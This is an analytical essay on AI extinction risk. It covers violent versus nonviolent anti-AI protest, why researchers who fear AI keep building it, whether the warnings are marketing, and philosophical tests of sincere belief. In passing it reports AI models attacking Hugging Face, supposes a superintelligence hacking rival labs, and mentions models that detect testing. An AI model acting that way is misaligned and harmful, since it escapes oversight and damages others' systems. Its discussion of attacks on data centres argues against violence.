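Chenoweth and Shay, in *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, also found that non-violent resistance had succeeded less often since 2001 and that incidental violence by protesters had become more common. The violence may have caused the failures, or protesters may turn to violence when they are losing. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) attributes the decline partly to cleverer governments and partly to changes in the movements. Non-violent campaigns still suffer far fewer deaths for their size than armed ones, whether or not they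 win.

Malm, however, wants a mostly peaceful movement with a violent wing. Researchers call such a wing's influence on the moderates a radical flank effect, and they have found that it can help or harm them. Herbert Haines showed in 1984 that moderate civil rights organisations in the United States received more money from outside donors as Black radicalism grew in the 1960s. But in 2015, Chenoweth and Kurt Schock studied the non-violent campaigns of 1900 to 2006 and found that armed groups fighting for the same cause did not, on average, make success more likely. These groups may have made it less likely by discouraging people from taking part.

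Experiments give Malm some support. In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg described animal rights and climate groups to 2,772 people in two online studies. Participants supported a moderate group more when the same movement also had a radical group that used tactics such as property destruction or violence. However, the groups were invented, so the studies didn't test how people respond to real destruction near their homes.

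Real violence seems to have had the opposite effect on American voters in the 1960s. Omar Wasow estimated in 2020 that violent protests after the murder of Martin Luther King moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to make Richard Nixon president. Non-violent protests, especially those that police attacked, had tended to win support for civil rights.

One commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* had reviewed this kind of research and was 80% sure that violent protests don't work, 90% sure that peaceful ones do, and only 40% sure that violence backfires. Others thought this overconfident, arguing that journals may be reluctant to publish results that favour violence and that successful movements tend to play down their own violence. Both biases are possible, and they would make violence look less effective than it is. The missing failures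 that Dworschak describes also bias the comparison against violence, because they make non-violence look more successful.

None of these studies is about a technology that companies are developing in several countries. Chenoweth and Stephan counted a campaign as successful if it brought down one government or freed one territory. A movement that succeeded against AI in the United States would still have to persuade China. The closest precedent is probably the effort to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, which Yudkowsky cites as a success for patient coalition-building and treaties. But it is a single case, and governments had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima before they agreed to any limits. A lone man with a firebomb is also unlike the organised campaigns in the data, which had thousands of members and leaders who could negotiate.

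The evidence therefore doesn't justify Yudkowsky's confidence that violence must fail. But before an attacker hurts anyone, he needs good reason to think that the attack will prevent the catastrophe and that nothing gentler will, and no study of past campaigns provides one.

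## Why do people help build AI that they think could kill everyone?

Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction help build it. Three people who share this fear made different choices within two days. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The next day, his colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him but kept his job. That same day, according to Axios, Paul Christiano, who has put the chance of "doom" at 50%, joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee.

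CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes Hubinger's post on X. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He thought Anthropic was doing what it could but had no plan so far "to solve alignment for superintelligence". (Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals people want it to have.) Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* reports that he later said the risk from present models is low and that he is worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself.

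Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that two more safety researchers at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account. Benton called it "broadly accurate". Outsiders were less calm, and the writer Cal Newport called his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objected that the public treats an alignment scientist's "10%" as an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI or has a record of predicting one.

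Gold's objection is a good reason to distrust the number, but the puzzle would remain even if Hubinger had said 2%. Few engineers would help build a dam they thought had a 2% chance of drowning everyone in the valley. In the thread announcing his resignation, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reprints in Turkish, Coxon wrote that people often ask why the researchers keep building AI if they really believe it is so dangerous. He answered that many people at OpenAI have not taken in what is at stake, while those at Anthropic think that "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

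### "Somebody else would build it anyway"

A researcher who gives this reason is arguing that she does no harm by staying, because her own work makes no difference to the risk. She thinks that if she resigned, the company would hire someone else and release the same model in the same month.

Suppose she puts the risk of extinction at 20% if she stays. Her resignation might raise that risk, lower it, or leave it unchanged. The table assumes that any change would be one in a million and that extinction would kill eight billion people.

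| What happens when she leaves | Risk if she leaves | Expected deaths, compared with staying |
|---|---|---|
| Her team falls behind, and the delay leaves more time for safety work | 19.9999% | 8,000 fewer |
| An equally good replacement starts the next week | 20% | no change |
| A less careful person takes over her work | 20.0001% | 8,000 more |

Her fear is the same in all three cases, but it gives her a reason to leave only in the first. Which case is most likely depends on her job. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and people who are better at that job make more powerful models. If he was hard to replace, his departure probably belongs in the first row. A safety researcher's departure more likely belongs in the last row, although safety work can also speed up the race by making a product easier to sell.

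People who say they are replaceable should also consider their pay. A company that offers a researcher millions of dollars must think she would be hard to replace with somebody cheaper. It may value her for work that has little to do with superintelligence, but she can't assume so.

Yudkowsky also thinks that departing researchers would be replaced, although he uses the point to argue against attacking them. This is much more plausible for one researcher than for a thousand. A company can fill one vacancy within weeks, but if half the staff left together, it might lose a year. Each of them could truthfully say that leaving alone would change nothing because the others are staying, even though together they keep the company going. Coxon thinks the companies know this. He said at Stanford University that they "only give lip service to slowing down" to prevent a mass exodus, according to NDTV's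 *I Like Money, Bro*.

Even if she makes no difference, some philosophers think she may still have a reason to refuse. In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family, who hears of a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he turns the job down, a keener chemist will take it and work faster. Someone who counts only results would tell George to accept. Williams thought this ignores that George himself would be making the weapons, against his own convictions. The argument for accepting also favours working slowly, so it doesn't justify trying to make the weapons as powerful as possible.

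### "Better us than them"

The second reason people give is that if somebody is going to build superintelligence, it should be the most careful company. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that slowing down would be good, but could make everyone less safe if it let "the least cautious actors" catch up. Goedecke explains that many researchers also expect the first superintelligence to stop every rival project, by hacking the other laboratories or persuading them to give up. It would then matter enormously who built it first.

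Suppose the risk of extinction is 15% if a careful company gets there first and 30% if a rival does. If the careful company stays out of the race, the risk is 30%. If it competes and has a 40% chance of winning, the risk falls to

0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 30% = 24%.

On these figures, the careful company should compete. But another fast competitor may make all of them hurry and skip tests. If that raises the two risks to 20% and 38%, the total risk is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 38%, or 30.8%, which is slightly worse than if the careful company had stayed out. So the argument depends on how much the company's presence speeds up the others, and nobody has measured that.

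It also depends on the gap between 15% and 30%. Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* raises the question of why an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly builds better AI, would make everyone safer just because it began at Anthropic. The usual answer is that a careful company could use its lead to slow down and make the system safe. Hubinger's admission weakens this answer. If Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence, its good intentions will help only if it is willing to stop and look for one while its rivals catch up. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing dangerous models, had included a commitment that applied regardless of what competitors did. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) lists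 this among the signs that the company's conduct doesn't match its warnings.

Every competitor can argue that it should build AI because it is the most careful, but they can't all be right. Musk and Altman helped to found OpenAI in 2015 partly because they didn't trust Google with the technology. Some of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic, which they wanted to be safer than OpenAI. Both companies added a competitor to the race that worried their founders.

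The Next Web describes a trap in which everyone thinks the risk is real and nobody thinks they can stop alone. People in that position should want a rule that binds them all. In July 2026, staff at the leading companies asked for something like that in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which called on the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Lichtenberg counts more than 1,100 signatures, including those of Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, while CBS News reports more than 1,300.

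The letter supports the signatories' claim that they are racing reluctantly. They gave up little by signing it, however, since they kept their jobs and didn't promise to slow down if the government did nothing. The companies' record is worse than their employees'. The Obsolete Newsletter, which covers the industry, points out that in 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed a Californian bill to impose binding safety rules on AI developers. The companies could reply that a law in one state would not have restrained China, but they could say the same of almost any law that one government could pass.

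### "Safety research needs the best models"

Some dangers may appear only in the most capable systems. For example, a model that can detect when someone is testing it poses problems for researchers that a weaker model does not. People who want to study these problems have a reason to work where the newest models are.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charitable funder Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic, makes a broader version of this argument. He thinks that a company at the frontier can develop cheap safety measures that its rivals will copy, try out policies that regulators could later make compulsory, and gather data about what advanced AI can do. He has said that humanity is handling AI about as badly as possible, though he still gives roughly even odds that things will go well.

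His former colleague Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written long reports on how AI might seek power, made the same move in November 2025. Carlsmith (2025) announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He put the chance that this kind of technology will destroy or disempower humanity in double digits, and said he was substantially more worried about misalignment than most of his new colleagues. He based his decision more on the difference he personally could make than on whether the company was good for the world.

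The need for access to study a model's dangers is a good reason for Carlsmith and people who test models to work at an AI company, but it doesn't apply to most of the staff, such as those who make the next model more capable or sell it to banks. Some safety researchers can also work outside the companies. CBS News reports that the British government's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. But outsiders depend on the companies for access, and Anthropic had not given its Claude Mythos 5.1 to any security body outside the United States.

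Coxon objects to the whole plan. In his thread he wrote that anyone who joins the race hoping to solve alignment along the way should be extraordinarily confident that no better course is available. He thinks there is a better course, and that an agreement between American companies on the pace of development has become more feasible because of incidents such as the July attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face.

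### "It could also save us"

An AI that could end humanity might also be able to cure diseases and protect people from other disasters. Goedecke writes that many researchers think humanity needs superintelligent AI to survive in the long run. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 25%, which leaves a 75% chance of outcomes he may consider well worth having. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he says he believes deeply in "our ability to prevail" and calls the view that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling.

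A 10% risk of extinction might be defensible if the only alternative to building superintelligence now were never building it, but people could also build it later, when they know more about how to control it. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence ended all death as soon as it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a ten-year delay would lose 600 million lives, or 7.5% of the eight billion people now alive. The delay would therefore save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 7.5 percentage points. If superintelligence prevented only a tenth of deaths, that threshold would fall to 0.75 points. Someone who also counts future generations should be willing to wait for a much smaller reduction in risk.

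Protection against other disasters isn't a reason to hurry either, unless those disasters are close. If humanity needs superintelligence to survive the next thousand years, it could spend thirty years on safety first.

The people who would bear the risk have not agreed to it. A patient may accept an operation with a 10% chance of killing her, but a surgeon may not operate without her consent, however good the odds. Coxon thinks private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to take the risk of building AI.

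### Pay, bias and belonging

Whether or not these four reasons are sound, people may hold them because they are convenient. AI researchers are often very well paid, and they work among clever friends on what they believe is the most important technology in history. Before starting at Anthropic, Carlsmith discussed the danger to his own judgement, since salaries and shares can distort what people think and people absorb the views of those around them. He also noted that his joining might make the public trust Anthropic more than it should.

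This kind of bias need not make people less afraid. Hubinger's colleagues can hear him put the risk at more than 10% without feeling that they should resign. People can take comfort in believing that their own work reduces the risk, however afraid they are. This belief is very hard to check, so it is easy to be wrong about.

Outsiders could tell the explanations apart to some extent if they had the right records.

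| If the main explanation is | one would expect |
|---|---|
| pay | people to stay until they own their shares and leave soon afterwards |
| motivated reasoning | people to think better of a company after it hires them, and those it rejected not to |
| conformity | people to express more doubt in anonymous surveys than in front of colleagues |
| the reasons they give | people to support limits that would bind their own company too, and to leave if it stopped being the careful one |

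Nobody seems to have collected such records, so the evidence is mostly about individuals, and even one person's behaviour can support opposite conclusions. Axios notes that Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares vested, whereas earlier researchers who resigned over safety had presumably waited for theirs. But he kept his shares in OpenAI. When the political scientist Robert Reich asked him why, he answered, "I like money, bro. I agree, it's blood money." He added that he would donate the money if he thought that would change anything.

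### Are the warnings marketing?

The four explanations above assume that the fear is sincere, but some critics say much of it is marketing. Hubinger wrote his post weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, and many people saw it as a calculated attempt to stoke fear, according to Axios. A 2023 article that SoylentNews reposted had already claimed that "the paranoia is the marketing." The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* offers a psychological explanation of how this could work. Studies going back to the 1940s show that speakers can persuade a sceptical audience more easily if they admit the weaknesses of their argument, so a company that admits its product's dangers may seem more honest about its capabilities.

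The companies with the most AI to sell mostly don't spread fear of extinction, which suggests that such fear doesn't help sell AI. When the Obsolete Newsletter checked in late 2024, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, but Elon Musk was the only current head of a big technology firm who had explicitly said that AI could end humanity. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called the fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, had said that AI was no different from a microwave oven.

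A defender of the charge can answer that Meta and Nvidia already had profitable products, whereas a young company has to raise money on a promise. But Sam Altman's public warnings became milder as OpenAI grew. In February 2015, before the company existed, he wrote that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023, when OpenAI was selling one of the world's best-known products, he left this threat out of the list of dangers he gave to Congress, and that November he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct. Amodei's public writing also became more optimistic as Anthropic grew. If the warnings had been meant to attract customers, they should have become stronger once the companies had something to sell. A commenter on the newsletter's article points out that Altman may also have behaved this way because he used the danger to win early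 support and dropped it when it became inconvenient. The newsletter's author thinks Altman probably meant what he wrote in 2015, but largely accepts the point.

The warnings are older than the companies. Yudkowsky was publishing them by 2008, seven years before OpenAI was founded. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, from If Anyone Builds It, he and Nate Soares recall that their side told Altman and Musk that starting OpenAI seemed foolish, and advised Amodei against making AI systems ever larger. This is their own account, and a nonprofit that warns of extinction also needs donors. Still, a sales campaign is unlikely to begin before there is a product and try to talk the founders out of making one. The companies did not invent the fear, though they may still exploit it.

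In a passage quoted by The Washington Times (2026), Coxon wrote that executives choose their words for the press "to sound sensible" but admit their fear in private. An employee of another leading company told The Obsolete Newsletter much the same about the founders. If these leaders were only pretending to be afraid, they would be calmer in private than in public. Both sources are insiders vouching for other insiders, but Coxon was leaving and no longer had Anthropic shares to protect.

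The share sale provides little evidence on this question. The Nation's *The Gospel According to Anthropic* found "omens of doom" in the company's prospectus, but investors can sue over dangers that a prospectus conceals, so lawyers would include them whether or not anybody was frightened. When trading began on 19 November, the shares rose 17% above their initial price, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). The warnings evidently didn't deter buyers, but they may not have attracted them either, since an investor can ignore extinction on the grounds that it would make every other investment worthless too.

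### Leaving and protesting

Several people had left before Coxon. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, resigned from Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger. A year later OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, left the company, as did Jan Leike, who complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that "the world is in peril".

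Leike and Sutskever both stayed in the AI industry after leaving OpenAI. Leike soon joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded his own company to build a safe superintelligence. They may have concluded that OpenAI was careless without concluding that nobody should do the work.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who has put the chance of AI killing everyone at about 80%, took a bigger financial risk. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After he had refused, journalists reported on these agreements, and OpenAI then said it would not take back former employees' shares.

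Others protested from outside. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike in front of Anthropic's office in San Francisco and demanded that the company end its part in the race. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began one outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi asked its head, Demis Hassabis, to say that DeepMind would stop releasing more advanced models if the other leading companies did the same. This demand followed from the companies' own argument, since a developer that races only because the others do would lose nothing by agreeing to stop when they stop. Trazzi ended his strike after about a week for medical reasons and the others went on for longer, but neither company changed course.

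Christiano sounded no less worried after joining OpenAI's board than before. According to The Business Times, he told an audience in November that for most of them "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". Coxon also still believed in the danger, but at Stanford he was no longer sure he had been right to resign, and said, "Maybe I'll go back." He thought he might have achieved more by staying and doing safety research.

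## When does inaction show that a belief is not sincerely held?

People who doubt that Paul Christiano could fear AI and still sit on OpenAI's board may suspect that he is lying, or that he believes in the danger in some weaker way than he believes that his car needs petrol. Philosophers have discussed the second suspicion mostly in connection with religion, because many people profess dramatic religious beliefs but live much as their neighbours do.

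### Grieving for someone in heaven

In *Meta-atheism*, the philosopher Georges Rey (2009) argues that many Western adults who know some science and say they believe in God are deceiving themselves, and that at some level they believe God doesn't exist. He isn't accusing them of lying, because people who deceive themselves mean what they say, like parents who exaggerate their child's talents even to themselves.

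Some of Rey's evidence comes from how people behave. He imagines a loving couple, both seriously ill, who say they believe in heaven. In one version, the wife leaves for a luxurious convalescent hospital, where her husband will join her in two years. In the other, she is about to die and he has two years to live. If he expects to meet her in heaven, he should be even gladder in the second version, but Rey predicts that he would grieve like anyone else. Rey also asks why people pray for the sick but never expect prayer to cure a wooden leg.

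The husband's grief has other explanations. He can't telephone his wife for two years, and he may be fairly confident of heaven without being certain. Parents cry when their children emigrate, even if they have already booked a flight to visit. Rey himself allows that weakness might explain why some Christians ignore Jesus's teaching about riches.

However, his argument depends on evidence as well as conduct. He thinks the case against God is so obvious that educated adults must know it, so he diagnoses self-deception and not just inconsistency. A critic who said the same about Evan Hubinger's fear of AI would have to show that Hubinger already has overwhelming evidence that AI is safe. Experts disagree about whether it is, so the critic can't take this for granted.

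Rey found a similar view in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill wrote that most Christians believe the doctrines of the New Testament "just up to the point to which it is usual to act upon them", but he denied that they were insincere. If Mill's description fits people who expect a catastrophe, they will do about as much as their friends do. They will sign an open letter that all their friends have signed, and they may give away their savings if their friends begin to, even without learning anything new about the danger.

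Self-deception should also make people avoid details. When Rey asks believers how exactly God brought about light by speaking, they often giggle, as if he could not be serious. Some people who fear AI do give details. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, for example, published a month-by-month scenario in 2025. But detail is weak evidence of belief, since novelists also write detailed stories they don't believe. Changing the details when the evidence changes is stronger evidence.

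### Religious credence and factual belief

Van Leeuwen (2014), in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, argues that people use the word "belief" for at least two attitudes. One is factual belief, such as a man's belief that there are almonds in his cupboard. He relies on it wherever it is relevant, draws conclusions from it, and loses it as soon as he looks and finds none. Van Leeuwen calls the other attitude religious credence, though "credence" here does not mean the probability a person gives to a claim. People act on a religious credence mainly in certain settings, and feel that acting on it is virtuous. They freely invent further details, and tend to give it up when they lose respect for a leader rather than when the evidence goes against it.

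Some of Van Leeuwen's evidence comes from the Vezo of Madagascar. Rita Astuti and Paul Harris told some of them a story about a ritual and gave others a plain description of a corpse, then asked whether the dead person could still see or think. Those who had heard about the ritual were more likely to say yes. The Itza' Maya of Guatemala say that some humans turn into animals, but they don't worry that the pork they eat might once have been a person. Van Leeuwen's *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation* also describes a study of Moroccan shopkeepers. Everyone who made a choice about charity during the call to prayer took the most generous option, but fewer than half did in the 20 minutes after it ended.

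If a man's fear of AI is like this, he will speak movingly about extinction and still plan for his retirement, without noticing any conflict. He will also keep his fear when a forecast fails. Van Leeuwen contrasts doomsday groups, which often survive the date they predicted, with the many people who expected computers to break down on 1 January 2000 and dropped the idea when little happened.

Harold Camping's followers don't fit either category, because they turned down real money but kept proposing new dates. Van Leeuwen allows for mixed cases, including "extremist credence", which guides people's conduct in every setting but doesn't change in response to evidence. The setting may also have influenced the followers, since the economists put their table outside a Bible study, and nobody knows whether the followers would have refused the $500 somewhere else, such as at work.

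It is also unclear how common religious credence is. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Religion as Make-Believe*, a review of Van Leeuwen's later book, points out that he offers no systematic evidence of how many religious people have this attitude and how many simply believe. Talmont-Kaminski (2016), in *Religious credence is not factual belief*, gives the example of rain dances. People who dance to bring rain expect a visible result, so a drought can prove them wrong.

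Van Leeuwen also thinks that ordinary speech reflects the distinction. *To Believe Is Not to Think* reports studies in which people in five countries tended to use different verbs for religious and everyday beliefs. In English, they were more likely to write that someone "believes" in a god and "thinks" that it is raining. Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone, but his verb is weak evidence of which kind of belief they hold, because English speakers also say "I believe" about trains and elections when they aren't quite sure.

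### Why aren't there more suicide bombers?

The philosopher Maarten Boudry and the biologist Jerry Coyne reject Van Leeuwen's theory. In *Maarten Boudry on the nature of religious beliefs*, Coyne (2016) summarises their thesis that religious people often believe much of their doctrine in the same factual sense in which they believe other things. Boudry and Coyne point to the hijackers of 11 September 2001, who put on flower water before the attacks because they expected to meet virgins in paradise.

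Van Leeuwen replies in *Beyond Fakers and Fanatics* that most religious people must have a different attitude to their doctrines from that of the hijackers. Surveys suggest that about half of the world's 1.6 billion Muslims think the Qur'an should be read literally. If half of those are men, and even 5% of the men believe in the martyr's reward as the hijackers did, there should be 20 million potential martyrs. But there were only 545 suicide attacks in 2014, the worst year on record.

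This argument also treats inaction as evidence of insincerity, here among a billion people, and it has the same weakness, because people can have other reasons not to act. A man may be certain that martyrs go to paradise but also think that anyone who murders airline passengers goes to hell. He may have children to look after. The small number of attacks shows that belief in paradise doesn't by itself turn people into bombers, but it doesn't show that peaceful Muslims believe in paradise any less than bombers do, or in a different way. Van Leeuwen also says that Boudry and Coyne recognize only fakers and fanatics. This may be unfair, because they wrote that belief varies in strength and isn't a single phenomenon.

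Neil Levy raises a different objection in *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs* (2017). He argues that people also fail to act on nonreligious beliefs, and that some people act on their religious beliefs wherever they are. He thinks that whether people act on an idea depends mainly on how intuitive it seems at the time, which depends partly on how easily they can bring it to mind and think with it. For example, adults who have studied mechanics at college still use naive ideas about motion when they predict where an object will go, because the physics they believe is too awkward to use in the moment.

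Van Leeuwen answers that "God is watching" is an easy thought to understand, whether or not one is in church, and that Levy cites no study showing that people find such ideas hard to process. That is a good reply about God, but Levy's explanation seems better suited to AI, since it takes effort to imagine a machine far cleverer than any human, let alone how it would kill everyone. If Levy is right, someone who fears such a machine will act on the fear when something makes it vivid, such as an AI system breaking into a real company, and the effect will fade as the news does, even though she believes in the danger throughout.

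### One star for the pizza

Since the 1980s, the anthropologist Dan Sperber has drawn a related distinction between intuitive and reflective beliefs. People form intuitive beliefs through perception and simple inference, and use them without thinking about it. They hold reflective beliefs because of some other belief. For instance, a pupil may believe that E = mc² because she believes her teacher is reliable, and write it in an exam without knowing what else follows from it.

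The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who has often worked with Sperber, used the distinction to explain how people reacted to the Pizzagate rumour. In 2016 people on the internet claimed that Democratic politicians were abusing children in the basement of a Washington pizzeria. The building has no basement. The Conversation's *Conspiracy theories are dangerous even if they don’t affect behaviour* recounts how Edgar Maddison Welch drove there with assault weapons and demanded that the staff release the children. Mercier contrasts Welch with someone who posted a bad review of the restaurant, which complained about the pizza and repeated the accusation.

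A person who thinks that children are imprisoned under a restaurant would not normally respond by writing a review. Almost none of those who professed to believe the rumour tried to rescue anyone, and Mercier infers that most of them held it reflectively. His evidence is better than Van Leeuwen's, because believers had milder options than Welch's, such as phoning the police. But many who accepted the rumour thought that powerful people were protecting the criminals, so they may have expected the police to do nothing. Others acted on the rumour by sending the staff threats, although people can also do that out of hatred for the politicians it accused.

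Someone with a reflective belief in a coming catastrophe can repeat the arguments for it and defend them well, but may not feel afraid or draw any conclusions about her own life. This doesn't make her insincere or her belief badly founded. Most people believe that smoking causes cancer because doctors have told them so, and many have quit as a result.

### Between belief and pretence

*Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition* calls philosophers who separate such attitudes from ordinary belief "splitters" and those who count them all as beliefs "lumpers". We can also describe a person who expects catastrophe but lives normally in several other ways, and each predicts different behavior.

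Daniel Dennett's phrase "belief in belief" means thinking it is good to believe something, whether or not one does. Someone may no longer believe in God, for example, but still think that people should. In a 2007 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the phrase to Carl Sagan's story about a man who says there is a dragon in his garage. When his neighbours offer to look, he says that it is invisible, and when they offer to listen for its breathing, he says that it is inaudible. He has these excuses ready, so part of him must already expect the neighbours to find nothing.

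Someone who doesn't believe in AI doom but thinks it is good to believe in it would profess it in public, perhaps because he thinks fear makes engineers careful. He would be upset if colleagues stopped professing it, and would have an excuse ready whenever anyone offered him a bet. He should also be calmer in private than in public, but Jacob Coxon reports that AI executives are less calm in private.

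Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that some questions about whether a person believes something have no yes-or-no answer. In one example, Ben learns that the bridge on his way to work is closed. He would tell anyone who asked that it is closed, but he keeps setting off towards it in the morning. Schwitzgebel treats a belief as a collection of dispositions to act, speak and feel in certain ways, and Ben has only some of them. Someone may likewise argue and worry as if catastrophe were near but plan as if it weren't. On this view, we can describe what that person says, feels and does, but there is no further fact about whether they "really" believe catastrophe is near.

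Tamar Gendler introduced the word "alief" in 2008 for an automatic response that can conflict with what a person believes. Visitors to a glass walkway above the Grand Canyon believe it will hold them, or they would not step onto it, but they still tremble. Conversely, a person who believes that civilisation may soon end can still feel safe because all her mornings so far have been ordinary. She should then behave normally when she acts out of habit but follow her belief when she stops to think, for example when she has a pension form in front of her. J. Robert Thompson argues against adding states like alief to the mental states we already recognise, because the same reasons would justify adding many more and the familiar ones can explain the behaviour. The explanation that she believes in the catastrophe but has strong habits leads to the same prediction.

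Inaction shows weakness of will only when a person thinks she ought, all things considered, to act. A woman who thinks that attacking a data centre would be wrong or useless therefore shows no weakness by not attacking it. A weak-willed person regrets her inaction, makes resolutions, and may accept help in keeping them. If a campaign asks her to sign up today for monthly donations that begin next year, she is likely to agree, whereas someone who only pretends to care would look for an excuse to refuse.

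### What restraint proves

These accounts differ about what is going on in a believer's mind, but a critic can estimate how much an action or omission tells him without choosing between them. He needs to know how common it is among sincere people and among everyone else who professes the belief. Let s be his confidence that a speaker is sincere before he sees what she does. Let a be the share of sincere people who would behave as she did, and b the share of insincere people who would. Afterwards his confidence should be

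sa ÷ (sa + (1 − s)b).

Suppose he starts out 80% confident that she is sincere, and that 99% of sincere believers and all insincere ones would not attack anyone. Learning that she hasn't attacked anyone should lower his confidence to 0.792 ÷ 0.992, or 79.8%. The 99% figure is generous to the critic, because it implies that one sincere believer in a hundred would turn to violence, far more than the evidence suggests.

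Suppose a woman says she expects the world to end in June, and an observer is 80% confident that she is sincere. Someone offers her a choice between a little money today and a larger sum in July. If 5% of sincere people and 90% of insincere people would choose July, and she chooses July, the observer's confidence should fall to 0.04 ÷ 0.22, or about 18%. If she takes the money today, it should rise to about 97%.

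| What she does | Sincere people who would do it | Insincere people who would do it | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrains from violence | 99% | 100% | 79.8% |
| Chooses the money in July | 5% | 90% | 18% |
| Takes the money today | 95% | 10% | 97% |

She has refrained from violence every day for years, but each further day gives him almost no new evidence, because a woman who thinks murder is wrong on Monday will almost certainly think so on Tuesday. If the days were independent tests, the evidence would add up, and ten of them would lower his confidence from 80% to about 78%.

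The percentages for the payment apply only to someone who is nearly sure of the date. If she had said the world had a 10% chance of ending by July, she would have good reason to wait for the larger sum, and perhaps 90% of sincere people would wait. The critic's confidence should then stay at 80%. He has to know how likely she said the end was before he can draw any conclusion from her choice.

"Insincere" is also a crude label here because it covers liars, people who deceive themselves, and people who value a belief they don't actually hold. A fall to 18% means she probably doesn't expect the world to end in June the way she expects the sun to rise, but it gives the critic no reason to call her a liar rather than place her in one of the other two groups.

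The same method can estimate how many people in a group are sincere, but not which ones. At the rates above, if 100 people professed to expect the end in June and 30 of them chose the money in July, about 71 of the 100 would be sincere. Some of those 71 would be among the 30 who chose the money in July.

### What makes a fair test

Suppose a man says that a lift's cable is about to snap, then takes the lift when he could have walked up one flight of stairs. His friends would be right to doubt that he believes what he said. The stairs take little effort, he is allowed to use them, and they keep him safe even if everyone else takes the lift. Someone who thought the cable was sound would have little reason to prefer the stairs.

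A fair test of belief uses an act that takes little money or effort, is permitted, is clearly useful to a believer whatever other people do, and is pointless to an unbeliever. The first three features make a sincere person likely to do it, so failing to do it is some evidence of insincerity. The fourth makes an insincere person unlikely to do it. The choice should be private, because otherwise an unbeliever might do it to win approval.

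Even the man in the lift might have been thinking about something else. Ben forgot the bridge, and a frightened person can get through most of a day out of habit. A fair tester therefore reminds people of what they have said and gives them time to choose. If Van Leeuwen is right that the setting affects whether people act on such a belief, the tester should also repeat the offer away from the meeting or church where they profess it.

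Critics rarely offer believers a choice like this. They tend to ask why believers haven't attacked something, stopped saving or quit their jobs.

| Challenge | Cheap? | Permitted? | Useful whatever others do? | Pointless to an unbeliever? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack a data centre | No, it risks prison and lives | No | No, others can go on building | No, people attack things out of anger or for fame |
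| Stop saving | Only if the end is near and almost certain | Yes | Yes | No, many people prefer to spend |
| Quit your job | Not for most people | Yes | Only if the aim is to enjoy the time left | No, people resign for many reasons |

Attacking a data centre has none of the four features, so a believer's failure to do it is close to worthless as evidence.

The challenge "if you believed that, you would stop saving" is much better when aimed at people who are very pessimistic. Suppose a man puts the chance of extinction within five years at 90% but keeps making voluntary payments into a pension that he can't touch for thirty years. Perhaps 60% of people who sincerely held that view would stop paying, while 15% of people who claimed it insincerely would not be paying anyway. A critic who was 80% sure the man was sincere should drop to about 65% on learning that he still pays. The critic can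 reasonably ask him why, and he may have an answer, such as a spouse who is less worried than he is.

The same test provides almost no evidence about the sincerity of someone with Hubinger's view. A 10% risk over a decade makes money in a pension slightly less attractive, and might raise the share of people who stop paying in from 15% to 17%. If he keeps paying, the critic's confidence that he is sincere should fall from 80% to 79.6%. It may be impossible to design a fair test for a belief this moderate, because a sincere person should behave much like everyone else in almost any private choice. The critic has to rely on other evidence, such as what the person tells friends in confidence and whether his estimate changes when the facts change.

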